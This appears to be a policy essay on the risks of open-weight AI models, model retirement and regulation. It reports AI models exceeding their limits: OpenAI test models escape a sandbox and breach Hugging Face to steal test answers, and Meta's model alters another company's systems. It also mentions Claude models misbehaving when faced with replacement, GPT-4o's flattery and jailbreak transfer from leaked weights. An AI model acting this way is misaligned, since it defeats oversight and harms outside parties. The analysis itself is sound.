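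If that is what happened, the reseller could have cut off the customer, and the host could have refused the requests or stopped serving the reseller. Either would first have had to notice something wrong, which is hard because legitimate testers also use ARTEX. A host could require proof that the target has agreed to the test, but many resellers have little reason to ask for it. A joint advisory on distillation by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes a grey market of such proxies, which Chinese companies use to get around American developers' safeguards and make their requests harder to trace.

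CrowdStrike's finding concerns only DeepSeek. The attacker may have reached GLM-5.3 through the same reseller, through another host or on a private server.

The breaches are therefore better evidence about poorly guarded services than about self-hosting. If DeepSeek had kept V4.1-Flash closed but sold access just as freely, the attacker could have carried out the same breaches. Open weights would have mattered more if DeepSeek had tried to stop the attack, because the attacker could have moved to another host or rented a server. Making American hosts liable, as Washington considered in July, would have affected this reseller only if it was American or depended on an American host.

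The developer of ARTEX tried to withdraw the program. *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the developer ended public releases on 8 October and that the project's page came down. *원본 막아도 복제·변종 50개 확산…中 AI 해킹도구 '아르텍스' 한국어판까지 등장* (최, 2026) counted at least 50 copies and variants less than two weeks later, including a Korean version. Developers who want to withdraw published weights face the same problem.

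### Espionage with the same tool

On 17 October, nine days after the developer withdrew ARTEX, CrowdStrike saw the start of another series of attacks that used it. CrowdStrike attributes the attacks to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" as the models used.

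The group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). In 11 days, one machine running ARTEX attacked organisations in at least 14 countries. Not every target was necessarily breached, but CrowdStrike describes extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East. It cited no confirmation from a government or victim.

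Other researchers had already found Chinese groups using DeepSeek. Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. Because this only compares attacks before and after that change, some of the increase may have come from more staff, new orders or better detection.

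According to BigGo ファイナンス's *中国系国家ハッカー、DeepSeek AI活用で攻撃量が倍増＝研究者* (2026), TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity among China-linked state hackers to its ability, low cost and relatively weak restrictions on hacking. A closed model could have all three. The same hackers also use ChatGPT and Claude Code when those suit them better.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, an open model helped investigate an attack that closed models had carried out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied programs to their test environment and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

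According to *GPT内测失控，入侵Hugging Face！GLM-5.2追查万条记录救场* (杨, 2026), the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released, then used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. They collected login credentials, moved through several internal groups of machines and took the answers from a database. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

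Hugging Face's own AI monitoring flagged the intrusion. To reconstruct it from more than 17,000 logged actions, investigators first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack data, as Boudier (2026) explains in *Be Ready Before the Attack*. The requests were blocked by the developers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

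The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Self-hosting also kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the company. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) notes that Hugging Face had not named the closed models that refused, so outsiders could not check how general the problem was.

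According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), Hugging Face's security team had contained the intrusion before GLM-5.2 helped with the forensic review. Some headlines gave the model too much credit, such as Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), which suggests that it stopped the attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next Web reports, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The investigation supports a narrower claim than Delangue's, that defenders sometimes need a capable model that won't refuse their requests. It doesn't settle the disagreement between the two men, because it began after the attack was over.

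An open model meets that need only for organisations that can run it. Hugging Face has the machines and engineers to do so, but its business depends on open models, so it also has an interest in recommending them. Boudier advises other companies to set up a model before they are attacked, which many small ones will struggle to do. A closed developer could instead approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but those defenders would have to send their attack data outside their own company.

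### What the open models added

Nobody can rerun these events with different models, so the answers below are estimates.

| Case | With a closed model? | With an older open model? | With no model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks | Probably, unless its developer noticed | Perhaps, with fewer successes | Probably, but more slowly |
| Vapor Panda | Probably; the group also used another commercial model | Perhaps, with fewer successes | Probably, against fewer targets |
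| Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, closed models did it | Probably not | Perhaps, by a team of experts |
| Hugging Face's investigation | Yes, with the safeguards lifted | Probably, with more mistakes | Yes, in days instead of hours |

The strongest evidence that AI mattered in the Korean attack is the attack's speed. In Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), the security professor Lim Jong-in estimates that human hackers would have needed weeks, if not months, to plan and carry out such a campaign. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers stressed that agents let one person attack many targets in a short time. The earlier fraud example included the number of criminals and their chance of success, but agents also increase the number of victims each criminal can try. They can therefore add harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

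President Lee said that people could now use AI to hack easily "even without specialized skills". The Korean case may be an example, but nobody knows how skilled the attacker was. The attacker left working files on servers where researchers could read them, which suggests carelessness but not necessarily a lack of skill.

An older open model may have been enough for this attack, because brokers' services and staff systems had weaker protection than the core networks. Researchers could test this by building copies of the compromised systems and running ARTEX against them with models released at different times. This would measure the newest models' marginal risk better than the number of people whose data leaked does.

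An older open model probably could not have carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The models that did it first escaped from a test environment through a flaw that nobody had reported, then broke into Hugging Face, a separate company. Even Kimi K3, whose weights came out later that month, never ran code of its own choice in AISI and CAISI's browser test.

The break-in was an accident during an OpenAI test, whereas the Korean attacker chose the targets. It still shows that keeping weights private does not prevent harm when the developer removes the safeguards. OpenAI could at least stop the test, change its systems and help with the investigation. It could not have done all of that if a stranger had been running a downloaded model.

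### Which attacks leave a record

Hugging Face could not tell from its log of thousands of the attacker's actions which model had produced them. When it disclosed the breach on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had tricked a closed model or used an open one without restrictions. The public learned which model was responsible within a week because OpenAI came forward. If a criminal had been running an open model on a private server, no developer would have had records to check.

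Developers of closed models and companies that host open ones can search their customers' requests for misuse and publish what they find, though a reseller may hide the customer from them. When someone runs a model privately, investigators usually have to rely on the attacker's mistakes. CrowdStrike learned which models were used in the Korean attack from files the attacker left exposed, and Vapor Panda's machine also exposed records of what its agents had done. A more careful attacker could have used the same models without anyone finding out.

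Researchers occasionally find signs that attackers host their own models. The South Korean security firm Genians found several indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used or experimented with language models on its own machines. This evidence shows that the group was interested in running models privately, but not how much the models helped it.

Uneven reporting could make the record misleading. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with self-hosted open models, and the public hears about 50 of the attacks with closed models but only 5 of the others. Closed models would then seem ten times as popular with criminals, even though criminals used both equally often.

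Closed developers' records aren't complete either. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health database in June 2026, and OpenAI didn't tell the government until several weeks later. A company with private records can delay publishing them or leave out cases that make it look bad. Security firms, which sell protection against attacks, also choose which attacks to write about.

Attackers often go unidentified. South Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected hacks from abroad since 2024, and the attackers remain unknown in 16 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). Without the attacker's files, investigators will rarely know which model was used, if any, so a count of known cases is a minimum. The Korean breaches show that criminals have used recent open models in attacks that harmed people, but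 the number of published cases is not enough to determine how often this happens, or whether open models cause more harm than closed ones.

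## Releasing the weights of older closed models

Some users and researchers want companies to release the weights of closed models they no longer sell. When a developer retires a closed model, users lose access to it, even if the company still has the weights. The best-known campaign concerns GPT-4o, long the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without notice, withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Users who reopened an old GPT-4o conversation got replies from GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". The next day OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to restore GPT-4o, and by 12 August all paying users had it again. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

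OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice when it announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had built the qualities people liked in the model, such as its warmth and its help with creative ideas, into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because it includes free users, who couldn't. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

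OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o would remain available through the API after its retirement from ChatGPT, so other companies could still build chat apps on it.

The largest petition, started by Sophie Witt, asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available. It had 21,900 signatures in mid-February, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* A separate petition, *Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025), asked for the weights. It had 1,234 signatures the day after the model's retirement and later reached 1,966. Support for Witt's petition shows how attached people were to GPT-4o, but it is little evidence of demand for open weights. Even *Save GPT-4o* (2026), which calls for open release in its title, also asks for a "Legacy Interface" for people who can't code.

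Jacqui Damore's petition describes GPT-4o as assistive technology for neurodivergent and grieving people, and collects accounts of better sleep and fewer panic attacks. These accounts come from people who chose to share them, so they show that some users valued the model greatly, but not how often it helped or harmed people. Damore also argues that removing the model may break American disability law. If a court agreed, the obvious remedy would be to restore the service, which wouldn't require releasing the weights.

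### What companies have done with their old models

Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest in releasing the weights of its older models. In March 2024 it published Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself* notes that this was the base model, not fine-tuned for any particular task. In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024, under a licence that forbids using it to train other large AI models.

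This time xAI released the finished chatbot but not the base model, the training data or the training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. Researchers can therefore study one Grok model before its final training and another after it, but they can't compare the same model at both stages.

Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would open-source Grok 3 in about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when someone on X asked whether it was still coming, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). It had still not been released in July, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion.

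Altman has made no such promise. He made his "wrong side of history" remark in response to a question about releasing weights. In the same answer, which Willison quotes, he added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter was "not our current highest priority". The company's later gpt-oss models were new models built for open release. 0dev's *Will Frontier AI Labs Ever Release Weights of Deprecated Proprietary Models?* reports that Altman had also hinted at releasing old models as "museum artifacts", but that no such release had followed.

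Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but does not promise to publish them. It gives four reasons for preserving them: users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, some Claude models behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement, and, most speculatively, models might have interests that matter morally. *Save GPT-4o* cites this commitment as a precedent, but it is a precedent only for keeping a model's weights.

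| Model | What the developer did | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | Published the base model in March 2024 | Yes |
| Grok 2.5 | Published the finished model in August 2025 | Yes, with limits on use |
| Grok 3 | Promised release for about February 2026 | Not by July 2026 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Withdrew it in January 2024 | No |
| GPT-4o | Removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it in the API | No |
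| Claude Opus 3 | Retired it in January 2026 but kept it for paying users | No |

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains the last case. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it. It also offers the model through the API on request. It doesn't promise the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

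### The case for publishing

Researchers have the clearest need for these weights. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* admits that researchers lose models they use "for ongoing and comparative studies". *Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks for the weights of text-davinci-003 because it was one of the first large models trained on people's ratings of its answers. Open models from the same years survive, but vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* points out that they show only part of how the technology developed.

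Continued API access, like that for Opus 3, would let researchers repeat many experiments but not study the model's internal calculations. A company could let approved researchers study those on its own machines without publishing the weights. If it sent researchers copies instead, the weights could leak, as LLaMA's did within days when Meta took that risk.

Users want continuity, and a published model can never disappear completely. But most users couldn't run GPT-4o at home. Damore (2026) guesses in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* that it has 300 to 500 billion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. At 4 bits each, the weights would take 150 to 250 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Damore's guides for running a replacement at home use smaller models.

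Most people would therefore depend on a host, and a host needs enough customers to keep its machines busy. According to its Hugging Face page, xAI's *Grok 2* (the name under which the company published Grok 2.5) takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight GPUs. People had downloaded it 9,066 times in a month, but none of the hosts that work with Hugging Face was serving it, and 92 users had asked for one. GPT-4o has a larger following and might attract a host. Releasing the weights of a less popular model may preserve its files but leave most people without a way to use it.

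One argument for releasing a retired model is that it would add little risk, because criminals can already download models that are at least as capable. Anthropic launched Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, and in hacking the gap is six or seven months. People could therefore probably download a more capable model more than a year before Opus 3 was retired.

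That argument relies on averages. An old closed model might still be better than current open models at one dangerous skill, much as the best closed models kept a long lead over Kimi K3 in browser exploits. Before releasing the weights, a developer would have to fine-tune the old model for misuse and compare it with current open models in each dangerous subject.

### Objections that weaken with age

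Releasing a model's weights reveals its design, such as how many layers it has and how it chooses among its experts. OpenAI avoided revealing its proprietary techniques in gpt-oss by leaving them out of the model, Fortune (2025) reported. It couldn't do that with GPT-4o, which it built for its own use.

In the forum thread *Open source deprecated models*, one user compares releasing an old model's weights to an engineering firm publishing the design of a discontinued valve, which would save competitors years of research. But an old valve design may still make a good valve, while a two-year-old language model is usually worse than one that competitors can download for free. A developer can also release the weights without the training data or the code, as xAI did.

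Another user in the thread thinks publishing an older model's weights would become reasonable once the "secret sauce" in newer models is very different. That is a better test than whether the model has been retired, because a company may withdraw a model while selling a successor built in much the same way. But only the company knows how much its methods have changed, so outsiders can't easily tell a good reason for delay from an excuse.

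This similarity also creates a security risk. An attacker who has the weights can test huge numbers of prompts on a private machine until some defeat the model's safeguards, then try those prompts on its closed successor. The more similar the two models are, the more likely this is to work. The months just after a model's retirement are therefore a bad time to publish its weights, but the danger should fall as the company retrains its models and replaces their safeguards.

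Developers also can't stop abuse of a model once they publish its weights. In a comment to the US telecommunications agency, OpenAI gave the example of government-backed hackers misusing GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Microsoft were able to detect and disrupt them because the hackers' requests passed through OpenAI's servers. This was a good reason to keep GPT-3.5 Turbo closed when it was among the better models available, but it's a weak one now that the same hackers can download GLM-5.3.

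### Objections that don't

A language model can repeat passages from its training texts, including copyrighted work and private information. While the model is closed, its developer can filter such passages out of the answers and add filters when someone complains. Once the weights are published, nobody can filter the output of every copy. The model's age does little to reduce the problem, because copyright lasts for decades and a medical history stays private. The problem could be worse for closed models than for most open ones, because developers of closed models often have users' conversations to train on. A developer can search for memorised text before release, but will find only what its testers think to look for.

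In 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4o's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous", according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*. The company also admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". A model can encourage a delusion without being near the frontier, so the arrival of better models does not reduce this danger.

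The argument that releasing a retired model adds nothing new works for hacking or chemistry, where a stronger model can do the same job, but it conflicts with campaigners' claim that GPT-4o's personality is irreplaceable. If they're right, other open models don't offer the same benefits and may not carry the same risks to vulnerable people, so releasing GPT-4o could add new risks.

Taking the model away can also do harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whom Willison quotes, pointed out that people who relied on GPT-4o for advice could experience its sudden removal as a loss. Altman acknowledged in February 2026 that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o through its API, so it would be hard for the company to argue that the model is too harmful for anyone to use. But with the API, OpenAI can still cut off an app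 that exploits lonely customers, which it couldn't do after publishing the weights.

Preparing a release costs money too, and the work may get harder as the people who built the model leave. The cost depends on how careful the developer is. For Grok 2.5, xAI posted 42 files with short instructions and a warning that the download might fail and need repeating. Testing a model for misuse and memorised text would cost far more. Still, publishing is a one-time expense, unlike hosting an old model, which costs money for as long as it runs.

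### The June 2026 shutdown

Customers can also lose a closed model that its developer still wants to sell. This happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US export-control directive of 12 June 2026, which barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no quick way to exclude only foreigners.

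Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that this didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

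*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argued on 1 July that the damage to trust from the government's decision on Fable 5 would last, even though the government had already reversed it. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the episode taught foreign governments and companies that depending on American AI is a risk. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promised access without borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls".

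Those announcements show that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show that many customers left. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter had also been growing well before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser put it at under 2% in late 2024 and about 61% among the top models in 2026.

The shutdown shows that a customer can lose a closed model within hours because of a dispute between its developer and a government. A firm running a downloaded model on its own machines would have kept working. A firm using an open model through an American host would have been less secure, because a government can also give orders to hosts, but the firm could have moved the model elsewhere.

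It is a much weaker argument for publishing retired models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest models, so a plan to release old models would not have covered them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who could manage with an older model already had one. Published copies of old Claude models would have helped if the government had blocked all of Anthropic's models or if the company had gone out of business. Even then, most customers would have done better with a newer open model, unless they had built their product around the behaviour of a particular Claude model.

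### Release after a fixed delay

A developer could promise to publish the weights of each main model a set time after launch. Musk's six-month promise for Grok 3 was close to this, although he counted from the release of the previous model's weights. Counting from launch is safer than counting from retirement, because a company could delay retirement indefinitely by continuing to sell the model to a few customers. It is also hard to say whether some models, such as Opus 3, have really retired.

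The right delay depends on the capability lag. The table uses Mozilla's estimates of a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time for task length, and assumes the model was the best available at launch.

| Delay after launch | How long open models have already matched it | Length of task the best open model can do, compared with the released model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 months | 1.2 times as long |
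| 12 months | 7.6 months | 2.6 times as long |
| 24 months | 19.6 months | 12 times as long |

If a developer released a closed model's weights after six months, the model could be the best open one in the world at hacking, where open models trail closed ones by six or seven months. After two years, it would be far behind the best open models.

A short lag between closed and open models makes delayed release safer but less useful to people who want a capable model, since they can already download a better one. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment and users who miss a particular model would still benefit. Many researchers could tolerate a two-year wait, but it would be much harder for someone who relied on GPT-4o every day, unless the company kept the model running in the meantime.

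The lag may also change after a company promises a release date. If China restricted exports of its best weights, open models could fall further behind, and the closed model might still be ahead on a date that looked safe in 2026. A developer could instead promise to publish once open models had matched its own in every dangerous skill. That would tie the release more closely to the risk, but someone would have to judge when the condition was met, and a company judging for itself could keep finding reasons to wait.

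In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi suggests that Anthropic arrange for others to take over its weights if the company ceases to exist, and to keep them until they are safe to release. Such a custodian could also serve companies that are still in business, publishing each model on a fixed date unless tests showed that it was still ahead of open models in a dangerous skill. It would also need to check each model for memorised private text and for harms like GPT-4o's flattery, because these risks don't shrink when open models are nearly as capable.

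## Regulating future models without banning existing ones

A company that promises to hold back its weights binds only itself. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that one company could publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another company would consider too dangerous to release openly. A law could bind every developer within its reach. Many people who want one would apply it to future models and leave existing ones legal, for these reasons:

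1. The open models already available add little risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, so a ban on those models would take them from law-abiding users and leave everyone else's copies in place.
3. Until a developer publishes a model, a rule can still keep the weights private.

Anyone who argues for banning an existing model has to show both that it is dangerous and that banning it would help. The case for controlling future models is easier to defeat than the case against banning existing ones, because control works only if regulators can recognise a dangerous model before release and have the power to stop its developer.

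### From the 2023 pause letter to Amodei

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, and the letter did not ask the company to withdraw it. PauseAI, a campaign group founded that spring, has also called for a halt to more capable general models, but its proposal would leave almost all existing AI legal.

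A limit set at GPT-4's level soon became very low. The smaller gpt-oss model is better at mathematics than the GPT-4 of 2023. A campaigner who kept the 2023 limit would now be asking developers not to train the kind of model people already run on laptops.

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise preferred monitoring open models to restricting them. Amodei's statement of July 2026 goes further by calling for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He would use the results to judge whether open release adds risk, instead of deciding that in advance. He opposes banning American businesses from using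 open models. His reasoning, which Anthropic published, is that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei's statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. A law could require the developer to publish the result, fix the model, or keep the weights private. Only keeping the weights private would reliably prevent the harm that makes irreversible release worrying.

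### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is very worried about AI but would tolerate open release for longer than many people who share his concerns. He explained why in a mid-2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* Anthropic had just announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt considered what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could provide such help.

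Greenblatt estimated that openly releasing such models would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought that open models of this kind would raise the chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33 points, or some chance of worse events. Greenblatt mentions that some pandemics kill far more people than others and that one publicised attack might inspire imitators, both of which would increase the expected deaths.

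At $1 million to $10 million per death, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that through ordinary benefits, open release would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model through an API. Greenblatt doubts that it would.

He still advises people who worry about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI dangers to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights help researchers outside the companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks that if these effects reduce the larger danger even slightly, the releases save more lives than they take.

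By his figures, a year of open release would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it reduced the larger danger by just one part in 16,000. That danger amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths, or 20 per cent of eight billion people, and 100,000 deaths is one 16,000th of that. Someone who expected a thousandth as many deaths from AI would need a reduction of one part in 16, which is much harder to believe.

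An effect of one part in 16,000 is far too small to measure, and it could just as easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt admitted that open models may also help outsiders make AI more capable. One reader pointed out that a state such as North Korea probably can't build a leading model but might be able to fine-tune one. Another found little sign that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, since most worked with small ones. If so, developers could keep their largest models closed and most of the research would continue. Greenblatt replied that people did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to bigger ones, but he agreed that the benefit was uncertain.

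He doesn't recommend the releases either. He calls them "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He thinks a company that decided on such a release without the backing of an impartial body would be acting aggressively towards everyone else.

In his view open release probably becomes harmful on balance once models can do one of the following:

- speed up AI research significantly, perhaps making progress in algorithms 1.5 times as fast
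- copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help
- significantly speed up research on new biological weapons, though he is less sure about this one

Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish models that capable, so he saw little need to campaign for a rule. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason to doubt that guess. The model can carry out long attacks on simulated networks by itself, and breaking into other machines is one way a model could spread. The release shows that a company may publish a model with some of the skills needed to copy itself and survive, though it doesn't show that K3.1 Pro could do so.

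Some of his remedies would work regardless of which models are public. He thinks that better checks on orders for synthetic DNA, including checks on the customer's identity, could remove most of the danger from amateurs at this level. Unlike a ban on new releases, a supplier's refusal to fill an order stops even a customer who got advice from an old model on a private machine.

### How an old model becomes more dangerous

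What people can do with a model can change after release, even though the released weights stay the same. Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to add ability. Moonshot more than doubled K3's hacking score by training it further to make K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had the money and staff to improve many skills at once, but a criminal group with a copy of K3 would only need to improve one.

Better software around a model can have a similar effect. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash produces text, and ARTEX, the program used in the South Korean bank attacks, turned that text into scans and break-ins. If someone writes a better version of ARTEX next year, V4.1-Flash will become a more effective hacking tool without anyone changing its weights.

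People can also use more computing on each task by letting the model try repeatedly. Even if only 1% of attempts produce a working exploit, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one. This works well in hacking, where the attacker can see at once whether the exploit ran, but badly in biology, where checking each attempt may take weeks in a laboratory and 300 different answers are little use to a beginner who can't tell which is right.

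New open models usually make these improvements to old ones less important. By the time better tools have made K3 more dangerous, criminals may prefer a newer model. But if a law stopped the release of stronger models, K3.1 Pro might remain the best one available for years, and anyone who wanted a more capable model would have a reason to invest in improving it. An effective rule on future models would therefore make the danger depend more on the existing models it exempted.

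### Whether tests can find the dangerous models

A rule based on what a model can do needs a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones. In mid-2025, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, which was already on sale, could significantly help amateurs make weapons if they got the best out of it. It had outscored expert virologists on a written test, and no public test ruled the danger out. The Cambridge laboratory trial later found no significant benefit for beginners, but it couldn't rule out a small one. A regulator asked in mid-2025 to approve the release of o3's weights would have had to rely on the worrying written test or wait months for the more reassuring trial results.

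Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose developers want to publish 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it would block 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. The chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and if its weights are openly released, the release can't be undone.

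A stricter pass mark would let fewer dangerous models through but block more safe ones. How strict it should be depends on how much damage one wrongly approved model could do, so it should vary by subject. For hacking, a regulator might accept missing some dangerous models because defenders can patch their systems. For pandemics, it might block ten harmless models to stop one dangerous one, especially if the developers could still sell access through an API.

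### Counting the computing instead

Several laws avoid judging a model's ability at the start by counting the operations used to train it. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump cancelled in January 2025. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses the same threshold.

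A standard formula estimates the computing from two numbers:

*Training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

In training, each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the 15.5 trillion it used for Kimi K2. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters in total. Even if all of them were active for every token, Z.AI would have needed about 52 trillion tokens.

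Both models therefore probably fall below the American threshold, unless their developers used an enormous amount of computing on further training in which the models practised tasks. A law based only on that threshold would probably not have covered GLM-5.3, the open model that most alarmed security researchers in September 2026. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover K3 if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens, as it probably did.

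Training keeps getting more efficient, so the models that fall below a fixed computing threshold become more capable every year. Distillation makes this worse by reducing the computing needed to reach a given ability. The July bill requires officials to consider efficiency gains when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. They would have to lower it to keep covering models of the same ability.

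Another weakness of thresholds based on money is that revenue is a poor measure of who can cause harm, even if it is a sensible measure of who can afford the paperwork. The bill would require a safety framework, a written plan for managing catastrophic risks, only from developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also face reviews by licensed outside organisations. A developer earns nothing when users host its model themselves, so a popular open model can bring in much less revenue than an equally capable closed one.

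A commentary in AI Frontiers makes the opposite objection to such thresholds. It describes a "regulatory cliff", where an open developer just above the line faces uncertain liability for what others do with its model, while one just below faces none. Özcan and colleagues point out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so some dividing line is needed to exempt small models from rules written for the largest. The change at the line would be less abrupt if crossing it only required a developer to test its model, and the test results determined any further obligations.

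### Developers in other countries

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the Trump administration's safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. The programme is officially voluntary, though he thinks companies take part because they fear export controls. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests a closed version would face. If anything, the tests before release should be stricter, since Meta couldn't withdraw the model after a similar accident.

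Including American open models would be easy compared with including Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm China too. MacCarthy also hopes for an agreement, and suggests that the United States could encourage one by requiring safety tests for any model sold to Americans, wherever it comes from. A Chinese developer that refused the tests would then lose American customers.

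That would put pressure on Moonshot, which earns money from its API and from large hosts, but much less on a developer that uploads a free file and sells nothing in America. The government could order Hugging Face to remove the file, but a site in another country could host it. Without an agreement, an American rule can delay dangerous American models and make dangerous foreign ones harder to use, but it can't prevent their release.

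### Banning some models now, or none

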